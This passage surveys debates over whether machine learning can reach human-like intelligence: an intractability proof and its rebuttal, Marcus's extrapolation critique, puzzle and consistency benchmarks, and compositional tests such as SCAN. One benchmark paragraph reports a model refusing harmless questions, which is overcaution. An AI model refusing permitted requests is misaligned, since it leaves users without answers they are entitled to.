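Here $p_A$ is the probability that the algorithm's behaviour is human-like, meaning in $B_s$, when the situation is drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, and $g$ is the success rate of blind guessing. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of $n$. In this example, with $n = 100$ and a margin of $1/n^2$, a success rate of 0.2501 is enough. The engineer's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success, $\delta(n)$, likewise shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of $n$.

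A method counts as tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. For $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, far more than any computer could perform.

To prove that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw pairs $(x, y)$ from some distribution, where $x$ is a string of $n$ binary digits and $y$ is a single one. The solver knows that one of two things is true and must decide which. Either some efficient program of length at most $k$ always predicts $y$ from $x$, or no program of that length, fast or slow, beats guessing by more than a minute amount. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general solution would also give fast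 solutions to a huge family of problems. Most experts believe those problems have no fast solutions, but this is unproven.

The reduction then goes as follows.

1. Suppose somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as the behaviour, set $K = k$, and let the method learn from the samples.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat the learning and testing many times and keep the best program.
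4. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

When a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly find a program that beats guessing if it is repeated enough times. When no short program beats guessing, the method cannot return one. The answer is almost certainly right in both cases, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Therefore, if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, neither does AI-by-Learning.

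Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human only until somebody tests it rigorously. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language and perception. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not avoid the problem, because a feasible way to make the pieces and fit them together would be a feasible way to make the whole.

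### Hard in the worst case

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the way people behave, but in their proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The second step of the reduction gives the learning method an arbitrary puzzle, but a method that learns human behaviour may be useless on arbitrary puzzles. The proof therefore rules out only a method that can learn every efficiently samplable distribution. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot feasibly be learned from examples.

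Results of this kind concern the worst case. Suppose that a host has 100 possible guests and a list of conditions, each with two alternatives, such as "Anna comes or Ben comes" and "Ben stays away or Carla comes". There are about $10^{30}$ possible guest lists, but the host doesn't have to go through them all. If she leaves Anna out, Ben must come, and then Carla must come. She follows this chain until it ends or reaches a contradiction. If it reaches a contradiction, she tries again with Anna in. She needs at most 200 such chains, two for each guest, to find a guest list that works or show that none exists. If conditions can have three alternatives, ruling out one still leaves a choice, and every known method takes exponentially long on the hardest lists. It would be a mistake to tell a host whose conditions all have two alternatives that her problem is hopeless because guest lists in general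 are hard. Guerzhoy compares drawing conclusions about human behaviour from the theorem to this mistake, using the same two problems in their logical form.

He also shows that the proof would rule out learning that is known to be possible. The proof doesn't depend on $\mathcal{D}$ being about people, so it would equally "prove" that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, though AlexNet learned to do this in 2012. It would also "prove" the same of learning even the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128.

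Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program which behaves like a person exists, which creates another problem for their argument. If that program exists, so does a learning method that ignores its data and prints the program, and for human behaviour this method succeeds immediately. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but its existence contradicts the claim that no fast method is possible. The computational difficulty appears only when a single method has to handle every distribution. Real learners don't have to, because their inductive bias suits them to some kinds of data at the expense of others.

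The theorem would cover the behaviour of real people if that behaviour were varied enough to contain the hard cases, and van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Guerzhoy replies that people who work through a long calculation write down the intermediate steps, and that learning is much easier if the data include them. Without those steps, it is easy to construct something unlearnable. If a clerk encrypts letters with a secret key, no learner could predict the coded text from the letters alone. Neither could another person, so failing at this would hardly make a machine less human-like. Most of what people do is far more regular. Their chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar.

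The theorem does not settle whether human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is. Language models' success at predicting ordinary text offers some evidence that it is. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would match the writer's choice about once in 50,000 tries. Language models do far better, and they usually improve when given more of the preceding text. Van Rooij and colleagues expect such successes to break down as situations become more complex, but that is now an empirical prediction.

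Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. In his taxonomy from the same year, he adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If no physical process could feasibly do so, then either the widely held belief about hard problems is false or humans are the result of an astronomically unlikely accident. This is a good reply to the view that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not work by sampling human behaviour, and it took place across a planet over billions of years.

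### Bodies, lives and goals

Other critics think machines fall short because they lack a body or a life. One early reply to Searle was to put the room inside a robot, so that a camera and arms would connect the symbol for "hamburger" to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. Critics who stress embodiment agree that a camera is not enough, but they want to explain what else living things have.

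Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, defines general intelligence as including reasoning, problem solving and learning, but also common sense, coping with ambiguity, finding new ways to represent what one knows, and setting one's own goals. Jaeger argues that only a living thing can set its own goals, because only a living thing makes itself. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, which also make up its membrane. The membrane maintains the chemical conditions that the proteins need to fold into working shapes, and the whole cycle keeps metabolism going. The cell therefore has a goal of its own, staying alive, which it pursues when it swims towards food. An algorithm's goals, by contrast, come from whoever built or uses it. Jaeger concludes that algorithms are extremely unlikely to produce AGI, and that if anyone ever creates it, they will do so in a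 biological laboratory.

The biology is sound, but the conclusion depends on defining intelligence to include self-chosen goals. An engineer who spends her career on problems her employer picks still needs intelligence to solve them. Jaeger could reply that she has goals of her own outside work, but those goals are not what enables her to solve the problems. He also accepts that computers can simulate self-producing systems, but insists that a simulation of life would not be alive. Whether a simulation of intelligence would be intelligent depends on whether intelligence is more like a storm, which makes nobody wet when it is simulated, or like addition, where the simulation gives a real sum. If it is more like addition, a machine that simulates intelligence is intelligent.

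Jaeger's other claims are easier to check. He holds that only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning can be formalized, so algorithms cannot deal with common sense or ambiguity. He contrasts the "large world" of organisms, where information is scarce and often misleading, with the "small world" of an algorithm, where everything is well defined. He writes that there are "no double-entendres in a purely syntactic construct". Yet language models produce explanations of puns and clarifying questions about vague requests. They may do this unreliably, or in a way that Jaeger would call mimicry. But he allows that an algorithm may mimic a particular task better than people perform it, so it is hard to say what performance would count against his view.

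In *An Unconventional Look at AI*, Salay connects intelligence to the use of symbols. In one experiment, a chimpanzee chose between two plates of treats, and the plate it chose went to another chimpanzee. The animals kept reaching for the fuller plate, even though this meant losing it. A chimpanzee called Sheba, who had learned some numerals, then chose between covered plates with numbers on the lids, and consistently picked the smaller number. The numerals let her choose without being tempted by the sight of the food. Salay argues that learning what a symbol stands for takes long, direct interaction with things, whereas an image classifier interacts only with pixels and never with cats. An eye, too, receives only light, but Salay answers that the whole animal does the seeing.

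While scientists were still working on a Covid-19 vaccine, Salay predicted from this that a system that tracks low-level regularities would probably not learn even the word "game", let alone a language, because, as Wittgenstein observed, the things called games have no single feature in common. Language models have since learned to use "game", and much more abstract words, mostly from text. Salay could still maintain that the words mean nothing to the model, but this is now a claim about understanding, which can't be supported by pointing to a failure to use the words.

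*A third transition in science?* goes further and rules out general AI. It argues that organisms keep finding new uses for things around them, that mathematics based on set theory cannot capture these uses, and that organisms therefore cannot be universal Turing machines, the idealised computers on which real ones are modelled. The paper concedes that a formal proof of this is probably impossible. Even if it is right about organisms, it would still have to show that a machine could not find new uses for things in some other way.

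### What a judge can conclude

Guerzhoy sorts objections to language models into five claims about human-level language: that no computer could produce it, that producing it would take too long, that no model could learn it from a feasible amount of data, that a network could not represent what it requires, and that it is not a computational process. A surprising number of the objections are about learning from feasible amounts of data, even when they sound broader. All of these claims except the last imply that models will fall short at something, and a system that did not fall short would refute them.

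The Chinese Room argument and the claims that a machine has no experience or no agency of its own could all be correct even about a machine that outperformed everyone at everything. Readers who want to know what a system can do can set them aside, but whether it understands has to be decided on philosophical grounds, because no test score could settle the question.

A system would refute the conclusion that van Rooij and colleagues draw from their theorem if it kept responding as people do, mistakes included, however rigorously somebody tested it. Solving problems that no mathematician could solve would not be enough, because that ability does not make a system human-like.

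## Testing whether a model generalises beyond its training examples

A system can pass a test by storing answers, so testers have to use cases unlike its training examples to find out whether it has learned a rule. Marcus centred his critique of deep learning on such cases.

Marcus distinguished interpolation, which means handling cases that lie among the training examples, from extrapolation, which means handling cases beyond them. People extrapolate easily in language. Anyone who hears "John pilked a football to Mary" can tell that "Eliza pilked the ball to Alec" is also good English, although the verb is invented. Marcus argued that neural networks could only interpolate, and that many of their other weaknesses, such as their need for huge amounts of data, followed from this.

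### Copying even numbers

Marcus's main evidence came from an experiment he ran in 1997 with small, three-layer networks. The network received each number as binary digits, so 7 switched on the inputs for 4, 2 and 1, and it had to produce the same digits as its output. Marcus trained it only on even numbers. It then copied the even numbers it had seen, such as 2, 4, 8 and 12, and some it hadn't, such as 6 and 14. But it failed on every odd number, returning 14 for 15, for example. Adding hidden units or layers made no difference.

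A network without hidden layers is enough to show why. Each output digit $y_j$ is a weighted sum of the input digits $x_i$ plus a constant $b_j$, and anything above one half counts as a 1:

$$y_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\, x_i$$

If the correct digit is $t_j$ and the loss is the squared error, the gradient for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ji}} = 2\,(y_j - t_j)\,x_i$$

The last factor is the input digit itself. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so for the ones-digit input this factor is always 0, and so is the gradient. The weights leaving that input keep the random values they had before training. The correct value for the ones-digit output is also always 0, so training drives that output's constant and its other incoming weights to 0.

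When the network is now given 15, which is 1111 in binary, the outputs for 8, 4 and 2 copy their own digits as they learned to, so each is 1 plus a small random amount from the untrained weights. The ones-digit output gets nothing from the first three digits. If its untrained weight from the ones-digit input is 0.1, its value is 0.1, which counts as 0. The network's answer is therefore 1110, or 14. Hidden layers don't change this, because the gradient for any weight is proportional to the activity of the unit it comes from, and the ones-digit input is never active during training.

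Marcus used the term "training space" for the region that the training examples span. If the numbers from 0 to 7 are encoded as three binary digits, they form the corners of a cube. When the training examples are all even, they lie on one face, and the odd numbers lie on the opposite face, outside the training space. If each number is instead encoded as a single quantity, 5 lies between 4 and 6, and the network only has to interpolate. Whether a case lies inside the training space therefore depends on how the system encodes it.

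In one sense, 14 isn't a mistake, because the training examples fit the rules "copy the number" and "copy the number and end it with 0" equally well. People prefer the first rule because they notice that the input and output use the same digits in the same order. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, imagine hiding this correspondence by using arbitrary symbols at each position and shuffling the output, so that "!h\*7@" might become "8j?:y". People would then struggle to extend the pattern to an unseen symbol too. A fully connected network is always in roughly this situation, because nothing in its design indicates that the last input corresponds to the last output.

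The difficulty also arises outside binary numbers. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) describes people who learn that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones. They will judge YY good and YZ bad. Suppose we swap the codes for Y and Z, but only in second position. The training words contain neither letter, so the swap doesn't change them, and a learner that treats all codes alike will learn the same thing. But the swap turns YY into YZ, so the learner must give both words the same score. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) had already shown that feedforward networks with any number of hidden layers have this limitation.

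### The infant study

Marcus contrasted the networks with babies. In 1999, he and three colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable sentences from an invented language. Some infants heard sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard the pattern ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants looked longer towards the source of the sound when the pattern was new to them. Because the syllables were also new, the infants could not have relied on which syllable usually follows which. A simple recurrent network, a type then popular for modelling language, could not tell the patterns apart, because training had not changed its weights for the new syllables. Marcus's team concluded that infants can learn rules with variables, such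 as "the first item is the same as the third".

Several modellers replied within months. According to Mitchell and Bowers, some of the replies changed how the network represented syllables, so that a new syllable shared some sounds with the old ones. Marcus's team had partly anticipated this. In a second experiment, they chose training syllables whose sounds gave no clue to the pattern of the test sentences, and the infants still noticed the difference. Other modellers gave a better reply, which stressed what infants already know. A seven-month-old has heard speech every day since birth, so her training began long before the two minutes in the laboratory, while the network started from random weights. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, add that the two sides never agreed on what kind of generalisation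 would count as success.

The infant result now looks doubtful. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories. It found no significant difference in looking times, and strong statistical evidence that there was no effect. Only one of the 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning. Infants may still be able to learn such rules, since dozens of smaller studies had reported success and looking time is an indirect measure. But the original study is no longer strong evidence that people have something networks lack. Adults can copy an odd number after seeing only even ones, but they have had years of practice at copying.

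### How networks get past the result

Mitchell and Bowers repeated the identity experiment with the numbers from 0 to 31. A fully connected network learned all the even numbers but got only 12% of the odd ones right, and it probably got those right because some of its random starting weights were large enough. A convolutional network got 100%. It uses the same few weights at every position, so whatever it learns about copying the twos digit also applies to the ones digit. Sharing weights restricts it to some of the functions that the fully connected network can compute, and this restriction makes it generalise better.

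Marcus had conceded in 2018 that convolution solves problems in which a familiar thing appears in a new place, but he objected that the solution was not general. Mitchell and Bowers went on to adapt convolution to the ABA and ABB patterns, where the syllables themselves are new. In both cases, though, they worked out the task's symmetry themselves and built it into the network. Their results refute the claim that networks cannot generalise outside the training space, but they don't show that a network could find the right symmetry by itself.

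A different encoding also helps. In the networks that failed, each item or digit had an input of its own, so a new item switched on an input that training had never touched. Geiger and colleagues instead gave each item a list of random numbers, so that every item used all the inputs. They trained a small network to say whether two items were the same, and tested it on items it had never seen. It was nearly perfect after a thousand or more examples. One way for a network to do this is to compute, for each number $a$ in the first list and the matching number $b$ in the second,

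$$\max(0,\, a-b) + \max(0,\, b-a) = |a-b|$$

The total over the whole list is zero only if the two items are the same, whatever the items are. With a similar encoding, a recurrent network learned to produce ABA sequences from correct examples alone. Geiger and colleagues agree that Marcus's networks could not have learned the rule, but attribute this to the encoding.

Language models use encodings of this kind, and they also have a mechanism suited to copying, called attention. It lets a model compare its current position in a text with earlier ones and retrieve information from those that match. If a text contains A, B, C and later A, B again, some attention components find the earlier B and copy whatever came after it. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) treats this as a basic case of extrapolation, since the same operation works whatever C is. In *Emergent Symbolic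 Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave an open model, Llama3-70B, the ABA and ABB patterns with randomly chosen tokens. After two examples, it completed a third correctly 95% of the time. Nobody had built the rule into the model, although every token had appeared in its training data.

However, language models still have difficulty copying. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of 128 to about 4,000 symbols, made from only two different symbols. The models often made mistakes, and on the longer strings the share of perfect copies was often well below half. Strings with many repeated stretches were especially hard. Wen and colleagues explain that a model could copy by keeping track of its position in the string, or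 by finding the place in the original that matches the last few symbols it wrote. The second method goes wrong if several places match. The small networks they trained and inspected used a mixture of the two methods.

They then changed how a network represents position, giving each token a line number and a place within the line, so that each symbol of the copy sits directly below its original. A network with a single attention layer, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, could copy strings a thousand times as long. As with convolution, the engineers had to supply the right bias. People make mistakes similar to the models'. Medieval scribes who looked up from a manuscript often resumed at a later occurrence of the same phrase and left out everything in between.

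The remaining way round the problem is to widen the training data so that fewer cases fall outside it. A network whose training data includes odd numbers, for example, does not need to extrapolate to them. Marcus thought this approach less useful for language than for images. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) applied the same argument to multiplication. A language model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, against about 5% for ChatGPT, but it did steadily worse as the numbers grew, while a calculator would get all of them right. Marcus concluded that the model was generalising by similarity and had never learned the procedure for multiplying.

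That was fair evidence about that model. But training on broader data has worked far better for language than he expected in 2018. When the training data covers much of the internet, a model rarely has to extrapolate in ordinary use, and it is much harder to tell whether it could.

### How to test for extrapolation

A convincing test starts with knowing what the training data covered. Marcus knew exactly, because he had chosen the numbers himself. Researchers can also choose the data for a model they train, or search the training data of an open model. They can't do either with the leading commercial models, so they have to write new questions and keep them private.

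The tester then changes only one thing. Marcus describes an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on models that answered questions about short passages. One model correctly named John Elway as the winning quarterback in a certain Super Bowl. The researchers then added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl", and the model got the answer wrong. Across sixteen models, distracting sentences of this kind cut mean accuracy from 75% to 36%. The models had evidently relied on matching words between question and passage much more than one would have thought from their original scores.

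Marcus's other example is the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A widely shared video described DeepMind's program as realising that the best technique was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a more efficient successor. It failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that the program had no general concept of a wall or a paddle, and had only learned what to do in particular situations.

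Researchers also need to compare the system with people, because the change may have made the task harder. In *HackAtari* (2024), researchers modified several old video games and tested both people and programs trained on the original versions. The programs' scores fell in every modified game, while people's scores rose in all but one, so greater difficulty does not explain the programs' lower scores in those games. In the exception, a boxing game, programs trained on the modified version did about as well as others had on the original. Programs could therefore learn the new version, but those trained on the original could not transfer what they had learned to it.

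Raw scores can still mislead when modifying a game changes its scoring. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), people averaged 1,358 points in the game Asterix and 20,384 in a modified version, about fifteen times as many. A program that pressed buttons at random also went from 219 points to 2,063, so much of the increase came from the scoring. A tester needs scores from both the random program and human players to judge what the change did.

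### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Changing the size of a problem is a natural test of whether a system has learned a rule, because a rule works at any size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, did this with four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each added disk roughly doubles its length.

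Shojaee and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them an explicit procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

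*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply mostly written by the language model Claude Opus, disputed this. It argued that the models were partly responding to the limit on their output, and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. Even at five tokens a move, a full solution for 14 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit allowed. It also pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so failing to find one shouldn't count against a model.

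The output limit cannot explain everything, since the models failed well before they reached it. But a long solution is also fragile. With ten disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves. A solver that knows the rule and makes the right move 99.9% of the time would complete all of them only about 36% of the time:

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$$

With thirteen disks, a solver that knows the rule but occasionally slips would have well under a one in a thousand chance of success. We would therefore expect a sudden collapse in accuracy from such a solver, as well as from one that never learned the rule. The models did not benefit from being given an explicit procedure, which suggests that they slipped in carrying it out, since they no longer had to discover anything. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* sensibly recommends letting models give the solution in other forms. For example, a short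 program that prints the moves would show whether a model knows the rule without making it write out every step.

The models in the study, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are now well out of date, so the study is more useful as a warning about how to read such tests. Slips matter as much as ignorance when judging whether a model is dependable, because the answer is wrong either way, but anyone judging whether the model has learned a rule has to tell the two apart.

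### Getting it right every time

A system that has learned a rule should also apply it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants in which a few details are changed. The models answered every question six times, without tools.

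The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get sixteen out of sixteen answers right when asked each of the four questions in a family four times. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

The stricter measure punishes even rare mistakes. If a model gets a question right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is

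$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

With five correct answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one third, although the single-try score is 83%. Some drop is therefore inevitable. A model that was right 97% of the time on every question would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on a few questions.

In most families where a good model made any mistake, it answered three of the four questions perfectly and made mistakes only on the other one. It evidently had the ability, but some detail of that variant caused it to fail. Often nearly all the models failed on the same variant. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, and they made few mistakes on the other three. Misreading a picture accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, often because one object partly hid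 another.

About 8% of the wrong answers fit Marcus's account better. In these, the model gave the familiar answer to an altered question, such as the textbook solution to a well-known riddle whose key condition no longer held. We would expect this of a system drawn towards its training examples, but people do it too. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that had never happened, three named a real treaty.

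People working with pen and paper got 91% of the original questions right on their single attempt, less than the best models. This overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four people solved. On the full set of candidate questions, people got 80%. The selection also worked against the models, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models got wrong. Nobody measured how consistent people are. If their mistakes fell at random, they would get sixteen in a row right only about a fifth of the time. So although the benchmark shows that models are less reliable than their usual scores suggest, it doesn't show that people are more reliable than models.

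It does show that people and models find different things hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest tasks. Someone who predicts a model's failures from what people find hard will therefore often be wrong.

### Results that are too high or too low

Contamination, which means that test questions or their answers were in the training data, makes a model look better than it is and can be hard to prove. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on two editions of the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. People did better on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 one, which suggests it was if anything easier, but the models did worse. The most likely explanation is that more of the 2024 questions were in the training data. To guard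 against contamination, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private.

An unfair format has the opposite effect. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless, and these refusals alone cut its consistency score from 67% to 63%. A user who needs an answer is right to count a refusal as a failure, but a refusal does not show whether the model could have counted the mugs.

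The time a model has to think also affects its results, far more on some tasks than on others. When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell from 98% to 55% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 70% to 67% on visual tasks. A tester who saw only the low-effort results would have concluded that the model could not reliably follow simple symbolic rules. Failure at the highest setting, as on the visual tasks, is much better evidence that a model lacks an ability.

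### Marcus's ten concerns in late 2026

Marcus thought general intelligence would need other techniques alongside deep learning, mainly because deep learning failed to extrapolate. He listed ten concerns, most of them worded as claims about deep learning "thus far". Some still hold, at least in part, but others are outdated. In 2018, for example, he knew of nobody who had tried to use deep learning for questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, which any chatbot can now answer.

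| Concern in 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | Still true of training. Once trained, a model can pick up a simple rule from two examples, as Yang and colleagues found |
| Learns superficially and transfers little | Mostly out of date for language models, but game-playing programs in *HackAtari* failed after small changes |
| Has no natural way to handle nested structure | Mostly out of date in practice, since models write long programs and proofs |
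| Struggles with open-ended inference | Out of date for everyday questions, though the best models in the tests by Kelly and colleagues reached only 89% consistency on reasoning and language |
| Is not transparent | Still true, although researchers have traced some mechanisms |
| Makes poor use of prior knowledge | Partly out of date: models absorb broad knowledge from text, but engineers rarely build in known laws |
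| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | Disputed, and needs tests of its own |
| Assumes a stable world | Partly true: training stops at some date, but a model can use newer information in its input |
| Gives answers that nobody can fully trust | True in a milder form: 96% to 98% right on one try, 86% when consistency counts |
| Is hard to engineer with | Partly true: models can run engineering projects for days, but without guarantees, and small error rates add up |

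## Testing whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways

A test case can be new because it contains something unfamiliar, such as an invented syllable, or only because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Compositional generalisation is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of parts learned separately. For example, a child who knows what "skip" and "twice" mean can understand "skip twice" without being taught the phrase. According to an old argument, neural networks have this ability only by accident.

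### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that nobody can understand "John loves Mary" without also being able to understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book lacks it, since she may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought is systematic too, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

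Their explanation was that thoughts have parts. If a mind represents the thought that John loves Mary as loves(John, Mary), it must have a symbol for each person, a symbol for loving and a way of putting them together, which is all it needs to build loves(Mary, John). In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, one unit might stand for the whole thought that John loves Mary and another for the whole thought that Mary loves John. A network could easily have the first unit without the second. A designer could include both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know what ensures that every mind has both. They allowed that a network could guarantee this by implementing a system of symbols. But then, they argued, the symbols would explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how the brain runs them.

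Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge is about explanation more than behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences: "John loves John", "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". A mind could speak it perfectly by memorising all four, but that would not explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three. A network could therefore pass every test of combination without answering the challenge, though a network that fails where people succeed is a poor model of people.

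A symbolic system does not strictly guarantee systematicity either, because a programmer could add a rule that allows "John" as the subject of "loves" but never as its object. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that adding such a rule takes extra work, and that a symbolic system without one is systematic by default. The dispute is then about whether networks are systematic by default, which depends on how people design and train them.

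The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave the main reply at about the same time. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, showed how a network can represent the parts of a thought without having a separate unit for each thought. Each person gets a list of numbers, and so does each role, here the lover and the loved. The network multiplies every number for a person by every number for that person's role, and adds the results for the two people. For example, let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the lover (1, 1) and the loved (1, −1). "John loves Mary" then becomes

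$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The network can recover John from the result, even though no single number in it stands for him. Half the sum of the two columns is (1, 2), which is John's vector, so John is the lover. Half their difference is (3, 1), which is Mary's vector, so Mary is the loved. "Mary loves John" gives a different grid, with 4 and 2 in the top row and 3 and −1 in the bottom row, and the same two operations recover Mary as the lover and John as the loved.

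Fodor and his allies objected that the representation of John is not really present in such a grid, so it cannot explain what the network does next. That seems too strict, since an operation that reliably recovers the representation can pass it to any later step. But Smolensky designed this scheme by hand, and according to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he accepted that it takes considerable ingenuity to make networks do what symbolic systems do automatically. It was still unclear whether a network could learn a similar scheme from data.

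### SCAN

Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni turned the argument into a measurable test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). The paper introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command has exactly one correct translation into a sequence of actions, drawn from six possible actions. For example, "jump opposite left after walk around left" translates as follows:

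1. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over: LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
2. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping: LTURN LTURN JUMP.
3. "After" puts the actions of the second phrase first, so the answer is LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP.

Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network, the type of model usually used for translation at the time. They split the commands into training and test sets in several ways, and the results depended greatly on the split.

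| Commands in the test | What the network had seen in training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | The other four fifths | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 to 48 actions | All those needing up to 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | 1.2% |

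The random test was easier than it looks because the network only had to join two familiar phrases. When Lake and Baroni trained a network on only 2% of the commands, it still got 54% of the rest right. The full test commands were new, but every phrase they joined with "and" or "after" had appeared in training, about eight times on average.

The longer commands also used only familiar words. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" takes 25 actions, 16 for the first half and 9 for the second, which is more than the network had ever produced. Some of the errors came from stopping at the wrong point. When the researchers forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

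The "jump" test comes closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The networks had practised "jump" thousands of times, but only on its own. Although they had seen "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination, they almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly. They did far better with "turn left" because commands such as "walk left" also include turning left, so they had seen that action combined with others. As with the even numbers in Marcus's copying experiment, the training data fitted an unwanted rule, here that a jump always stands alone.

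Lake and Baroni therefore gave the network some examples of "jump" in combination. With eight different examples it got 38% of the other combinations right, and with 32 it got 88%. Networks could evidently learn to combine "jump" with other words, but gradually, not in the all-or-nothing way one would expect from a rule. Even the successful "turn left" network made strange mistakes. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

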